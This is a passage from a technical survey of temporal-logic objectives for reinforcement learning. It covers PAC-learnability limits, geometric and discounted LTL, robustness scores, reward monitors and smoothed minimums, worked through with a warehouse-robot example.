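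To cover every other non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues find a repeating trace whose verdict can still flip after any number of repetitions. For G ¬h, a robot that has stayed out of the zone for a million steps can still enter it on the next. They then label the states of the junction worlds so that leaving in one direction preserves the verdict and leaving in the other flips it. The result also applies to a learner that can put a simulator into any state and try any action, so training in simulation does not avoid this limit unless someone can read the probabilities from the simulator.

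Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms, including the two-discount method of Bozkurt and colleagues, on a junction world with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each p, the rate of near-optimal policies came close to 1 with enough samples, but the number needed to reach 90% rose steeply as p fell. These algorithms can therefore learn good policies, but someone who doesn't know p can't tell whether they have done so after a given number of samples.

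### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The theorem is about a single algorithm that must work in every possible world, so knowing something about the world can be enough to make a guarantee possible. Yang and colleagues point to earlier work that gives a PAC guarantee if the user specifies the smallest non-zero transition probability. Suppose an engineer knows that any move that can slip does so, on average, at least once in 1,000 tries. Such a move has at most a 5% chance of going 3,000 trials without a slip, so the robot can test each move in each place that many times and stop. The guarantee depends on the engineer being right, and trials without slips can't confirm the assumption, because a move that slips much more rarely could produce the same record.

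Another option is an algorithm that runs for a set time and reports the smallest ε it could establish, though that ε may be 1, which is no guarantee. The theorem applies only to learning from samples, so it doesn't rule out proving that a finished policy satisfies G ¬h in a known model.

### Why a fixed reward can't replace the formula

Discounted reward has PAC algorithms, but a formula cannot always be translated once and for all into a plain reward, as a small example from Littman and colleagues shows. In warehouse terms, the robot must reach the charger without touching the hazard zone. A short cut always crosses the zone for one step. A detour avoids the zone with probability 1 − p but otherwise leaves the robot stuck in it for ever. Under the rule, the detour is better for any p below 1, because the short cut always breaks it.

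Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, the reward for reaching the charger is 1, and the penalty for each step in the zone is r. If p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the agent take the detour. If p is 0.3, no penalty does, because a stuck robot incurs the penalty at every step, so raising r makes the detour look even worse.

An automaton fixes this case by remembering the first entry, so the agent is penalized only once. But in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) show that automata aren't enough in general. They look for a translation that uses the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities, and that ensures the policy with the best return always has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. They prove that no translation of "eventually c" or "always g" into discounted reward can do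 this if it leaves the world itself unchanged, even if the reward can depend on the agent's entire history.

The proof compares a fast, risky option with a slow, certain one. Suppose a ramp takes the robot to the charger in one step with probability 0.99 and otherwise leaves it stranded. A queue lets it through with probability 0.0001 at each step, so the robot eventually reaches the charger with probability 1. The queue is therefore the better choice under "eventually c". With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, however, the ramp is worth 0.98 and the queue about 0.01. A discount factor closer to 1 would make this queue worth more than the ramp, but a slow enough queue would still be worth less.

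Long-run average reward works for both of these rules. For "always g", the agent earns 1 per step as long as it has never left safe floor. For "eventually c", it earns 1 per step once it has reached the charger. Averaging fails for GF c because a robot that charges once every million steps satisfies the formula but earns almost the same average as one that never charges. The average can therefore favour a policy that charges constantly with probability 0.99 and never with probability 0.01 over one that is certain to keep charging but does so rarely, although the second is more likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues proved that averaging fails for GF c when the reward automaton reads only the labels, and they left open whether an automaton tailored to a particular set of states could succeed.

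The two-discount reward doesn't contradict these results, because its threshold for the discount factor depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Another problem is that a learner can usually find only a policy that is close to the best. For safety rules, Alur and colleagues prove that no step-by-step translation into discounted reward can ensure, in every world, that a policy whose return is close enough to the best also has a probability of satisfaction close to the best. This remains true even if the translation may add memory to the world, as the product MDP does.

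### Geometric LTL

Littman and colleagues respond by changing the logic. In geometric LTL, every temporal operator has a random lifetime. At each step it survives with probability u and expires with probability 1 − u, so it lasts 1/(1 − u) steps on average, or 100 steps for u = 0.99. "Always g" now means that g holds until the operator expires, and "eventually c" means that the robot reaches c before then. (The paper calls the parameter μ, which is the probability of survival in its worked example but the probability of expiry in its tables.)

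The construction resembles the automaton method, except that the automaton has random transitions. For "always g" it has three states: running, accepted and rejected. While running, it moves to "rejected" if g is false; if g is true, it moves to "accepted" with probability 1 − u and otherwise keeps running. Software combines the automaton with the world, as in a product MDP, and gives a reward of 1 when the automaton reaches "accepted". The expected reward is the probability that the formula holds, over both the randomness of the world and the random lifetimes.

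The value of "always g" in the slippery world follows from a single step. The robot avoids slipping with probability 1 − p. After that, either the operator expires, which counts as success, or the same situation begins again. So the value V satisfies

V = (1 − p)[(1 − u) + uV]

and therefore

V = (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − u(1 − p))

For p = 0.001 and u = 0.99, V is about 0.91, where exact LTL gives 0. Littman and colleagues print a simpler approximation, (1 − u)/(1 − u + p), which agrees to two decimal places here. Other choices of u give very different answers:

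| Survival probability u | Average lifetime in steps | Value if p = 0 | Value if p = 0.00001 | Value if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Exact LTL | unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At u = 0.99, an error of 0.0001 in the estimate of p changes the value by at most 0.01, whereas in exact LTL the same error can change it from 1 to 0. If the robot picks the wrong aisle because the risk there was too small to notice, it loses very little soft value.

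*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that an objective is PAC-learnable if, for every ε, there is some number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The learner can then ignore everything after step H and use a known algorithm for finite tasks. Exact "always g" fails this condition because two runs can agree for a million steps and still score 1 and 0. Geometric LTL meets it, and so does the two-discount reward at any fixed pair of discount factors. In both cases, the guarantee is for the softened objective, and the number of samples needed is finite but may be very large.

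Littman and colleagues demonstrate the logic in two 25-cell grid worlds where a robot must reach a red cell without touching blue and then go to a green cell. In one of them, the best policy goes around a blue barrier on the way to red and straight through it afterwards, which the formula allows. The combined model has 98 states. These examples illustrate the logic in known worlds and don't measure how fast an agent learns.

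*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) says that the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL is unclear. The robot's charging rule, "always eventually c", is an example. In Littman and colleagues' construction, the outer operator can expire, and count as satisfied, while the inner one is still pending. If both have a survival probability of 0.99, a robot that never charges satisfies the rule with probability 0.50, so giving every operator the same u, which looks like the natural default, is a poor choice here. Raising the outer operator's average lifetime to 10,000 steps lowers this probability to about 0.01.

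### Discounted LTL

Discounted LTL gives less weight to later events, without using randomness. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2016), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, develop it alongside LTL[F], a separate logic that weights the parts of a formula. In discounted LTL, the designer chooses how the value of "eventually c" falls towards 0 as c is delayed. They show how to check whether a known, non-random system reaches a given score. With exponential discounting, this is no harder in complexity terms than checking ordinary LTL. If formulas may also average two scores, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it in every case.

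With exponential discounting at rate λ, "eventually c" is worth λ^n if the robot first reaches the charger at step n. "Always g" is worth 1 − λ^n if g first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails. With λ = 0.99, a robot scores about 0.10 on "always g" if it first enters the hazard zone at step 10, 0.63 at step 100, and 0.99 at step 500.

For a single operator, these scores equal the probabilities in geometric LTL with u = λ, because an operator that survives each step with probability λ is still active at step n with probability λ^n. The two logics differ when a formula combines operators. Discounted LTL scores "A and B" as the lower of the two scores, whereas geometric LTL multiplies the two probabilities on a given trace because the operators expire independently.

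Alur, Bastani and colleagues study discounted LTL in environments with unknown transition probabilities and prove that a PAC algorithm exists. They also find that it matters whether all operators share one discount rate. The table shows what was known in 2023, when they published.

| Objective | Memory the best policy needs | Exact solution in a known world | PAC learning in an unknown world |
|---|---|---|---|
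| LTL | Finite | Exists | Impossible |
| Discounted LTL, several rates | May be infinite | Open | Exists |
| Discounted LTL, one rate | Finite | Exists | Exists |

If a formula uses a single discount rate, software can translate it into an automaton that gives ordinary discounted rewards. This translation is impossible for the exact versions of "eventually c" and "always g".

Discounting changes what the agent does when its requirements conflict. Suppose the only way to the charger leads through the hazard zone, and the formula is F c ∧ G ¬h. Under exact LTL, every policy fails, so none is better than another. Under discounted LTL, entering the zone later raises the safety score and lowers the charging score, and the formula's score is the lower of the two. Alur and colleagues show that the best policy for a formula of this shape waits until the two scores are equal. With λ = 0.99 and a short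 crossing, the robot stays out of the zone for about 69 steps, then drives through it to the charger and scores about 0.5. This compromise might be reasonable for two competing delivery deadlines, but for a hazard zone it means that the best policy includes a planned safety violation.

### What a high score still guarantees

A score for "always g" limits the risk of early violations. Suppose a policy has an expected score of 0.99 with λ = 0.99, so it loses 0.01 on average. Every run that enters the hazard zone within T steps loses at least λ^T. The probability of such a run is therefore at most 0.01/λ^T, which is 2.7% for T = 100. For T = 1,000, the bound is far above 1 and therefore useless. With λ = 0.9999, the same score would limit the risk over 1,000 steps to 1.1%.

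So the rate determines how long the guarantee lasts, and no formula or data set supplies it. Developers can sensibly base it on how long the robot has to work before someone inspects it. A lower λ makes training easier because the learner doesn't have to detect such rare slips, but it can also hide a serious risk. A robot that slips once in 1,000 steps on average scores 0.99 at λ = 0.9, although it would almost certainly enter the zone during a 10,000-step shift.

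The main alternative to softening is a fixed horizon. "Never h in the next 10,000 steps" is finitary, so it has a PAC guarantee, and a violation at step 9,999 counts as much as one at step 1. But the formula doesn't cover anything after the horizon, and the agent must track the remaining steps with a counter, which can make the product MDP up to 10,000 times larger. Geometric LTL doesn't need the counter because the chance of expiry is the same at every step.

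## What changes when a formula can be partly true?

Discounted LTL grades a run by when it breaks a rule. Another approach grades it by how narrowly it keeps or breaks the rule, so a learning agent can improve its grade even while the formula is false.

Suppose that the warehouse robot must always stay more than half a metre from the hazard zone. Call a step "clear" if it does. The robot's margin is its distance from the zone minus the required 0.5 metres. It is also heading for the charger, and it counts as "at the charger" when it is less than 0.2 metres away. A five-step run might look like this, with all figures in metres:

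| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the hazard zone | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Margin for "clear" | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Margin for "at the charger" | −3.1 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

The robot never enters the zone, so G ¬h holds, but at step 3 it breaks the stricter clearance rule, "always clear". Exact LTL gives this rule the value "false", while a graded version gives it the worst margin, −0.2, where the minus sign indicates a violation.

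### Building a score from its parts

A quantitative semantics assigns a formula a number on each trace. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed one for metric temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time bounds. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, developed one for signal temporal logic (STL), whose basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities. For both logics, the signed number is called robustness.

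Li, Vasile and Belta brought this score to robot learning in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. Their truncated LTL (TLTL) also uses inequalities as basic facts, but it applies to finite runs of any length and doesn't require time bounds. They give the example of a robot that has to put a beer in the fridge. In STL, the designer would have to guess how long each part of the task should take, and too short a guess could make the task impossible for the hardware.

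The score of a basic fact is the margin by which its inequality holds. The scores of larger formulas follow by recursion, where ρ(φ, t) is the score of φ from step t onwards:

- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(G φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, i) over all steps i from t to the end
- ρ(F φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, i) over the same steps
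- ρ(φ U ψ, t) = the maximum, over all steps i from t to the end, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, i) and the lowest value of φ at steps t to i − 1

In the example, "always clear" scores −0.2, its negation scores 0.2, and "eventually at the charger" scores 0.1. To score "clear until at the charger", we take the charger margin at each step and the worst clearance before that step, and keep the lower of the two. This gives −3.1, −2.2, −1.4, −0.6 and −0.2. The formula's score is the maximum, −0.2, which is negative because the robot reaches the charger but comes too close to the hazard zone on the way.

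STL restricts the minimum or maximum to a time window. For example, if the window for "always clear" covers only steps 4 and 5, the score is 0.3. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) gives the full recursion in this windowed form.

The score of −0.2 contains more information than "false". The designer can see from it that the route was 20 centimetres too close at its worst point, and that this run ranks above one with a worst margin of −0.4. If training moves the route 10 centimetres further out at step 3, the score rises to −0.1, although the formula is still false.

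But the score depends only on the worst step. A robot with a margin of −0.2 at all five steps gets the same score as this one, although it spends five times as long too close to the zone. Widening the margin at step 4 from 0.3 to 3 metres does not change the score. An agent trained on this score therefore gets information about only one step in the run, which is one reason researchers often replace the minimum with a smooth approximation.

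### What the sign guarantees

Robustness is sound, meaning that a trace satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. The proof starts with atomic formulas and proceeds by induction to the formulas built from them.

- Basic facts: a positive margin means that the inequality holds, and a negative one means that it fails.
- Negation: if −ρ(φ) is positive, then ρ(φ) is negative, so φ is false and ¬φ is true. The other case is the same with the signs swapped.
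- Conjunction: if the smaller of two scores is positive, both are positive, so both parts are true. If the smaller is negative, at least one part is false, and so is the conjunction.
- Disjunction: if the larger of two scores is positive, at least one part is true. If the larger is negative, both parts are false.
- Temporal operators: on a finite trace, "always" is a conjunction over steps, "eventually" is a disjunction over steps, and "until" is a disjunction of conjunctions, so the earlier cases cover them.

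A score of exactly 0 doesn't show whether a formula is true or false. At 0.5 metres from the zone, for example, "clear" is false and "not clear" is true, but both score 0. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) also notes that a true formula doesn't always have a positive score.

If a signal satisfies a formula with a positive score, every signal that differs from it by less than that score also satisfies the formula, according to a theorem restated in *Logical Signal Processing* (2020). If our robot had scored 0.3 for "always clear", position errors of up to 29 centimetres at every step could not have hidden a violation, because a position error changes the robot's measured distance from the zone by at most the size of the error.

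The score is a cautious estimate of the true tolerance, which can be larger. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) notes that the absolute value of the recursive score never exceeds the distance to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict. For example, "clear or not clear" is true whatever the robot does, but at a margin of 0.1 it scores only 0.1.

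All of this applies to one trace at a time, and a good average over many runs proves less.

### Scores between 0 and 1

The other common scale runs from 0 for "false" to 1 for "true". Conjunction is still the minimum and disjunction the maximum, but negating a formula with value v gives 1 − v.

LTL[F], Almagor and colleagues' logic for weighting the parts of a formula, uses this scale. Its basic facts are still either true or false, and the intermediate values come from functions that the designer can add to the formula, such as a weighted average. Suppose the robot should ideally stay on the charger for two consecutive steps, and the designer gives the first step a weight of ¾ and the second ¼. The formula "eventually, this average" is then worth 1 if the robot ever stays for two consecutive steps, 0.75 if it only ever stays for one step at a time, and 0 if it never arrives.

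A formula in LTL[F] has finitely many possible values, and Almagor and colleagues prove that any condition on its value can be translated exactly into an LTL formula. In the charger example, "the value is at least 0.75" is equivalent to F c. A designer can therefore grade behaviour in LTL[F] and still use the automata and verification methods for ordinary LTL, although the translated formula may be exponentially longer.

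*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a finite-trace version, LTLf[F], in which the basic facts themselves have values between 0 and 1. In one task, Cartpole, a cart has to balance a pole. The fact "balanced" has value 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees. The value of "at the goal" is the cart's position divided by the goal's position.

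No single threshold separates true from false for these values, so only 0 and 1 are reliable. At half the permitted angle, "balanced" and "not balanced" both have the value 0.5, although the exact version of the first is true and that of the second is false. Halfway to the goal, "at the goal" also has the value 0.5, but its exact version is false because it requires the cart to be within 0.1 of the goal.

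A designer can restore the guarantee by scaling every basic fact so that 0.5 is the boundary between satisfaction and violation. If we limit the robot's margins to between −2 and 2 metres and compute 0.5 + margin/4, the five steps score 0.875, 0.65, 0.45, 0.575 and 0.75. "Always clear" then scores 0.45, which is a violation because it is below 0.5. This is the signed score, shifted and rescaled, so the proof above still applies.

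### Metres, seconds and degrees

Suppose the robot must also keep its load's tilt below 10 degrees and reach the charger within 60 seconds. On one run it comes 0.2 metres too close to the zone, tilts the load 5 degrees too far and arrives 30 seconds late. The score of the conjunction is −30, which reflects only the lateness, so fixing the clearance would not raise it. But if the designer had recorded clearance in millimetres, the score would be −200, and only fixing the clearance would raise it.

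Changing units can't change the sign of a score, so it doesn't affect soundness, but it does change which problem the agent works on first. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) notes that a score that combines different units has no direct physical interpretation, and suggests dividing each quantity by its known operating range. With ranges of 2 metres, 45 degrees and 60 seconds, the three shortfalls become −0.1, −0.11 and −0.5. These ranges make one metre of clearance count as much as 30 seconds, so choosing them is also a judgement about priorities.

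*Video2STL* (2026), which trains robots on STL formulas written by a vision-language model, divides each formula's score by a scale and applies the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign. This stops formulas with large scores from dominating. The method then averages the results. Unlike a minimum, an average isn't sound, because it can be positive even when a formula is violated. With a scale of 0.5 metres, our robot's score of −0.2 becomes −0.38. If a second formula's result is 0.9, the average is 0.26, although the robot broke the clearance rule.

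### From a score to a reward

The score of a whole run is available only when the run ends, so Li and colleagues give it to the agent as a single reward at the end of each episode. Even a failed episode then produces an informative reward, but in a 500-step episode the agent still has to work out which actions mattered.

The alternative is to score the run so far at every step. For "always clear", our robot would receive 1.5, 0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The reward at step 4 is −0.2 because of the close pass at step 3. Without that pass, it would have been 0.3 at the same spot. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) argues that this dependence on history makes robustness unsuitable as a reward for long tasks when the learning algorithm assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action. The paper uses robustness only to evaluate and compare policies.

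A score for an unfinished run may also be misleading, because later steps can change it. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that must contain the final score. After step 3, the final score for "always clear" lies between −0.5 and −0.2. The lower end is the margin of a robot at the edge of the zone or inside it. The upper end is negative and can never rise, so the violation is already certain.

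Rules about recurrence are harder to score. On an infinite trace, the score of GF c depends only on how close the robot keeps coming to the charger in the long run, so no finite episode affects it. On a finite trace, the scores of GF c and FG c both depend only on the last step. In the extended version of their paper, Adalat and Belardinelli point out that the last step is always the current one when software recomputes the score at every step. In Cartpole, "eventually stay at the goal for ever" therefore becomes an ordinary reward for the cart's current position.

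In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) deal with recurrence by going back to the automaton. Their software first lists the cycles through accepting states. After each episode, it finds the cycle on which the agent made the most progress and rewards each transition along that cycle. A robot that must keep visiting the charger and the packing station would earn some reward for reaching the charger, even if it never reached the packing station. Shah and colleagues say the method can also incorporate quantitative scores, which could reward the robot for getting closer to its next transition.

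### Toast and robotic arms

Earlier researchers had combined STL robustness with Q-learning in discrete worlds. Li and colleagues describe their work as the first to use temporal logic for reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions. They trained a simulated three-joint arm on two tasks. In the first, it had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the second, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding three obstacles. They compared the robustness reward with two others. One was a discrete reward that gave fixed values for goals and collisions. The other was a continuous reward based on distances, whose weights they tuned by grid search.

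On the first task, the tuned distance reward did about as well as the robustness reward. On the second, the robustness reward was clearly better, and the discrete reward did not produce a useful policy. But Li and colleagues measured success by robustness, which favours the agent trained on it.

A test on a physical Baxter robot used a more independent measure. The robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster without hitting the toaster or the table, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained on a hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper. Ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26% (at 95% confidence). Li and colleagues also removed the toaster during training and let the gripper pass through the space where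 it would stand, so the method didn't make learning itself safe.

They attribute the good results to the minimum, which directs the agent's effort to the part of the task it is currently doing worst. They also warn that this works only if the parts have comparable scales. They had to rescale the gripper's position by hand because it ran from 0 to 100.

A small error in the operators can undo soundness. "Don't hit the table or the toaster" means avoiding both, so its score should be the smaller of the two margins. The printed formula for the toast task uses the larger one, which would stay positive if the gripper were inside the toaster but clear of the table. This may be only a misprint, since the method generates the reward from the specification.

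### Quantitative reward monitors

Adalat and Belardinelli reward the agent at every step with the current value of an LTLf[F] formula, multiplied by a weight. Their software translates the formula into a quantitative reward monitor, a small state machine with registers that store running minimums and maximums. The number of states and transitions grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

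As in a product MDP, the monitor's state serves as the agent's memory. Adalat and Belardinelli state that a policy needs no other memory, but their definition of the combined state leaves out the registers. Two visits to the same combined state can then bring different rewards, as in the "always clear" example, so the claim seems to require adding the register values to the state.

When there are several formulas, the agent receives the sum of their rewards, so success on one could compensate for violating another. To prevent this, violating a safety formula triggers a veto, which gives the agent a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode. The designer has to set this reward carefully. If the robot normally loses a point per step as a time penalty and the veto reward is 0, it can avoid the penalty by driving into the hazard zone.

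Adalat and Belardinelli compared three rewards in 12 simulated environments: each environment's hand-written reward (with an added goal term in Cartpole), a Boolean monitor and a quantitative monitor. They used Q-learning with 500 runs for each of the six grid worlds, and proximal policy optimisation, a neural-network method, with 10 runs for each of the other six environments. The table gives "task completion", a score from 0 to 100% that the agent never sees. The score is averaged over training, so it reflects both how fast the agent learns and how well it finally performs.

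| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cartpole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Frozen Lake (grid) | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking (grid) | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi (grid) | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
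| Island Navigation (grid) | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt (grid) | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban (grid) | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, though often by a small margin. It did worse in Frozen Lake, which contradicts the paper's claim that it always does at least as well. The hand-written reward beat both monitors in nine environments.

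The largest gains can't be attributed to grading alone. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, the quantitative monitor also gave the goal five times the weight and added a reward for speed. In Pendulum, the formulas were the same, but the Boolean version of "upright" required the cosine of the angle to be exactly 1, which almost never happens in a continuous simulation. Cartpole is a fairer comparison because the formulas and weights were the same and the Boolean threshold was reasonable. The gain there was 2.4 percentage points.

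The extended paper describes the "quantitative" monitor as using ordinary true-or-false facts in four of the grid worlds, including Frozen Lake. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that grading by distance to the goal didn't help in such grids, because it drew the agent towards tiles that were close to the goal but surrounded by holes. A warehouse robot would have the same problem if its charger were just behind a wall. Its score would rise as it approached the wall, and going round would lower the score at first.

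The results on learning speed are mixed too. Adalat and Belardinelli count a run as converged when its average reward stops changing much. The quantitative monitor converged faster than the Boolean one in three grid worlds and more slowly in the other three. In the six continuous environments, the quantitative monitor never converged within the training budget, while the Boolean monitor converged in three. A run can meet this test even if the agent almost never reaches its goal. In Acrobot, one of those three environments, the Boolean agent completed 4.8% of the task.

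## How are formulas made differentiable, and what does smoothing cost?

Neural network training usually follows a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each input would change a score. The exact robustness of "always clear" has a gradient, but because this robustness is a minimum, its gradient gives the network very little guidance.

The robot's five margins were 1.5, 0.6, −0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 metres, and only the lowest, at step 3, affects its score. The gradient is therefore 1 for step 3 and 0 for the other steps. Once the margin at step 3 rises above 0.3, step 4 has the lowest margin, so its gradient becomes 1 and step 3's becomes 0. In a 500-step run, the gradient is typically 0 for 499 of the steps.

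Many reinforcement learning algorithms don't need this gradient because they treat the reward as an externally supplied number. The gradient matters when software differentiates through the score, for example to backpropagate through a physics simulator or a network that predicts a trajectory.

### A soft minimum

The usual smooth replacement for the minimum is the log-sum-exp function. For margins ρ₁ to ρₙ and a sharpness b, it is

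softmin = −(1/b) · log( e^(−bρ₁) + … + e^(−bρₙ) )

The exponentials make the smallest margin dominate the sum, and the logarithm converts the result back to metres. For the robot's run, the exact minimum is −0.2, and the soft minimum is −1.13 at b = 1 and −0.20 at b = 10.

At b = 1, the five steps receive 7%, 18%, 39%, 24% and 12% of the gradient, so training improves the whole approach to the hazard zone at once. At b = 10, step 3 receives 99% of the gradient. The designer must therefore choose between an accurate score and a gradient that reaches many steps.

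The size of the error follows from the formula. Let m be the true minimum. The sum contains the term e^(−bm), and none of its n terms is larger, so it lies between e^(−bm) and n·e^(−bm). Taking logarithms and dividing by −b gives

m − (log n)/b ≤ softmin ≤ m

The error is largest, at (log n)/b, when all the margins are equal. For b = 10, that is 0.16 metres over five steps but 0.62 metres over 500. A robot with a constant margin of 0.5 metres for 500 steps would score −0.12, although it never came too close. Keeping the error below 5 centimetres over 500 steps requires a b of about 124. At that sharpness, a step whose margin is 5 centimetres better than the worst step's gets only 1/500 as much gradient as the worst step.

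*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) builds a logic around a closely related operation, the harmonic p-sum, which combines two positive numbers x and y into (x^(−p) + y^(−p))^(−1/p). Its logarithm is the soft minimum of log x and log y with sharpness p. Proofs in this logic also have numerical values, computed by combining constants according to the rules of the proof, which is a more ambitious aim than attaching a smooth score to an existing logic.

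### Errors on the safe side

The log-sum-exp approximation never exceeds the true minimum, so a positive soft score for "always clear" means the robot kept the rule. A negative score is inconclusive. This is weaker than the soundness of exact robustness, but it suits a safety rule because a run that breaks the rule never gets a positive score.

Another common smoothing is a weighted mean, in which each margin ρ has a weight proportional to e^(−bρ). It never falls below the true minimum, but it can overestimate it. For the robot's run at b = 1, it gives +0.33, so the robot would wrongly appear to have kept the rule. Dividing the sum inside log-sum-exp by n removes the downward bias for equal margins, but the result can also overestimate the minimum.

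| Replacement for the minimum (exact value −0.2) | b = 1 | b = 10 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | −1.13 | −0.20 | Never too high |
| Exponentially weighted mean | +0.33 | −0.20 | Never too low |
| Log-sum-exp divided by n inside the logarithm | +0.48 | −0.04 | Never too low |

The weighted mean has the correct sign for this run once b exceeds about 2.7. But no fixed b is enough for every run, because positive margins elsewhere can outweigh a small enough violation.

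For "eventually", which takes a maximum, the direction of the error is reversed, so the log-sum-exp score is never too low. Suppose the robot stops 10 centimetres short of the charging area and waits there for five steps. The exact score for "eventually at the charger" is −0.1, but the soft score at b = 10 is +0.06. A weighted mean that favours the largest margins never exceeds the true maximum, and here it gives the correct −0.1.

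Nesting the two operators can therefore lose the one-sided guarantee. For example, a rule might require the robot to reach the charger within a 50-step window from each of 10 consecutive starting steps. The robot again stays parked 10 centimetres short. With log-sum-exp at b = 10 for both operators, the inner "eventually" scores −0.10 + 0.39 = 0.29, and the outer "always" subtracts 0.23, leaving +0.06. The score is positive even though the robot breaks the rule at every starting step. With 10-step windows and 50 starting steps, the same robot would score −0.26.

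A designer can avoid overestimating the score by using log-sum-exp for "and" and "always", and the weighted mean for "or" and "eventually". Every operator then gives a value no higher than the exact minimum or maximum it replaces. The errors can't combine into an overestimate, because raising an input never lowers an exact minimum or maximum. A positive score therefore proves that the formula holds, provided "not" appears only in front of basic facts.

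When both "and" and "or" are smoothed cautiously, "eventually c" no longer has the same score as "not always not c", although the two are equivalent in LTL. Much software derives "or" from "and" by reversing signs, which keeps that equivalence but turns a cautious "and" into an incautious "or".

### What a proof about a loss function covers

It is easy to make mistakes in such definitions, as the toaster formula showed by using "larger" in place of "smaller". One remedy is to define the loss function (the number that training is meant to reduce) in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. Fleuriot's soundness theorem for soft LTLf, for example, has been formally proved.

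That theorem describes the limit as the smoothing parameter γ shrinks to 0, but training uses a positive γ. If the smoothing is log-sum-exp, γ corresponds to 1/b, and with γ = 0.1 a robot that satisfies a rule perfectly at five steps gets a loss of 0.16 instead of 0. A developer who wants to use the loss as a test still needs an error bound for the chosen γ. The proof also covers only the loss function, so it doesn't guarantee that training will reduce the loss to 0.

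### Averages that keep or give up the sign

When the overall score is just the worst individual score, improving the others doesn't change it, a problem researchers call "shadowing." Averaging the scores solves this problem but isn't sound. Researchers have designed several semantics to combine the soundness of the minimum with the average's sensitivity to every score.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, prove that there is a limit to how well this can work. No "and" operator can be sound, smooth everywhere and idempotent, where "idempotent" means that combining several equal scores gives the same score back. Their argument needs only two scores:

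- Hold the first score at 0 and make the second positive. Soundness requires the combined score to change sign as the first score crosses 0, so by continuity it must be exactly 0 there, whatever the second score is.
- Starting from two scores of 0, raising the second alone therefore has no effect. The same is true of raising the first alone.
- If the operator is smooth, raising both by a tiny amount ε must then have no effect either, to a first approximation. But idempotence requires the result to be ε.

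Each semantics gives up something different. The exact minimum isn't smooth. Log-sum-exp isn't idempotent, and it is sound in only one direction.

The arithmetic-geometric mean stays sound. If any score is zero or negative, it averages the scores, counting positive ones as 0, which gives −0.04 for the robot's run. If all scores are positive, it adds 1 to each, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. The result has the right sign but jumps when the lowest score crosses 0. As the margin at step 3 rises past 0, the combined score goes from 0 to about 0.60.

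Varnai and Dimarogonas propose a weighted average that avoids the jump and stays sound. Each score's weight depends on how far it is above the worst score, relative to the size of the worst score. For the robot's run, the average is −0.18 at the gentlest setting they plot. Its gradient can still be discontinuous where several scores tie for the worst.

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, give up soundness deliberately. Their operator is the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

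(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(μδ)) / n

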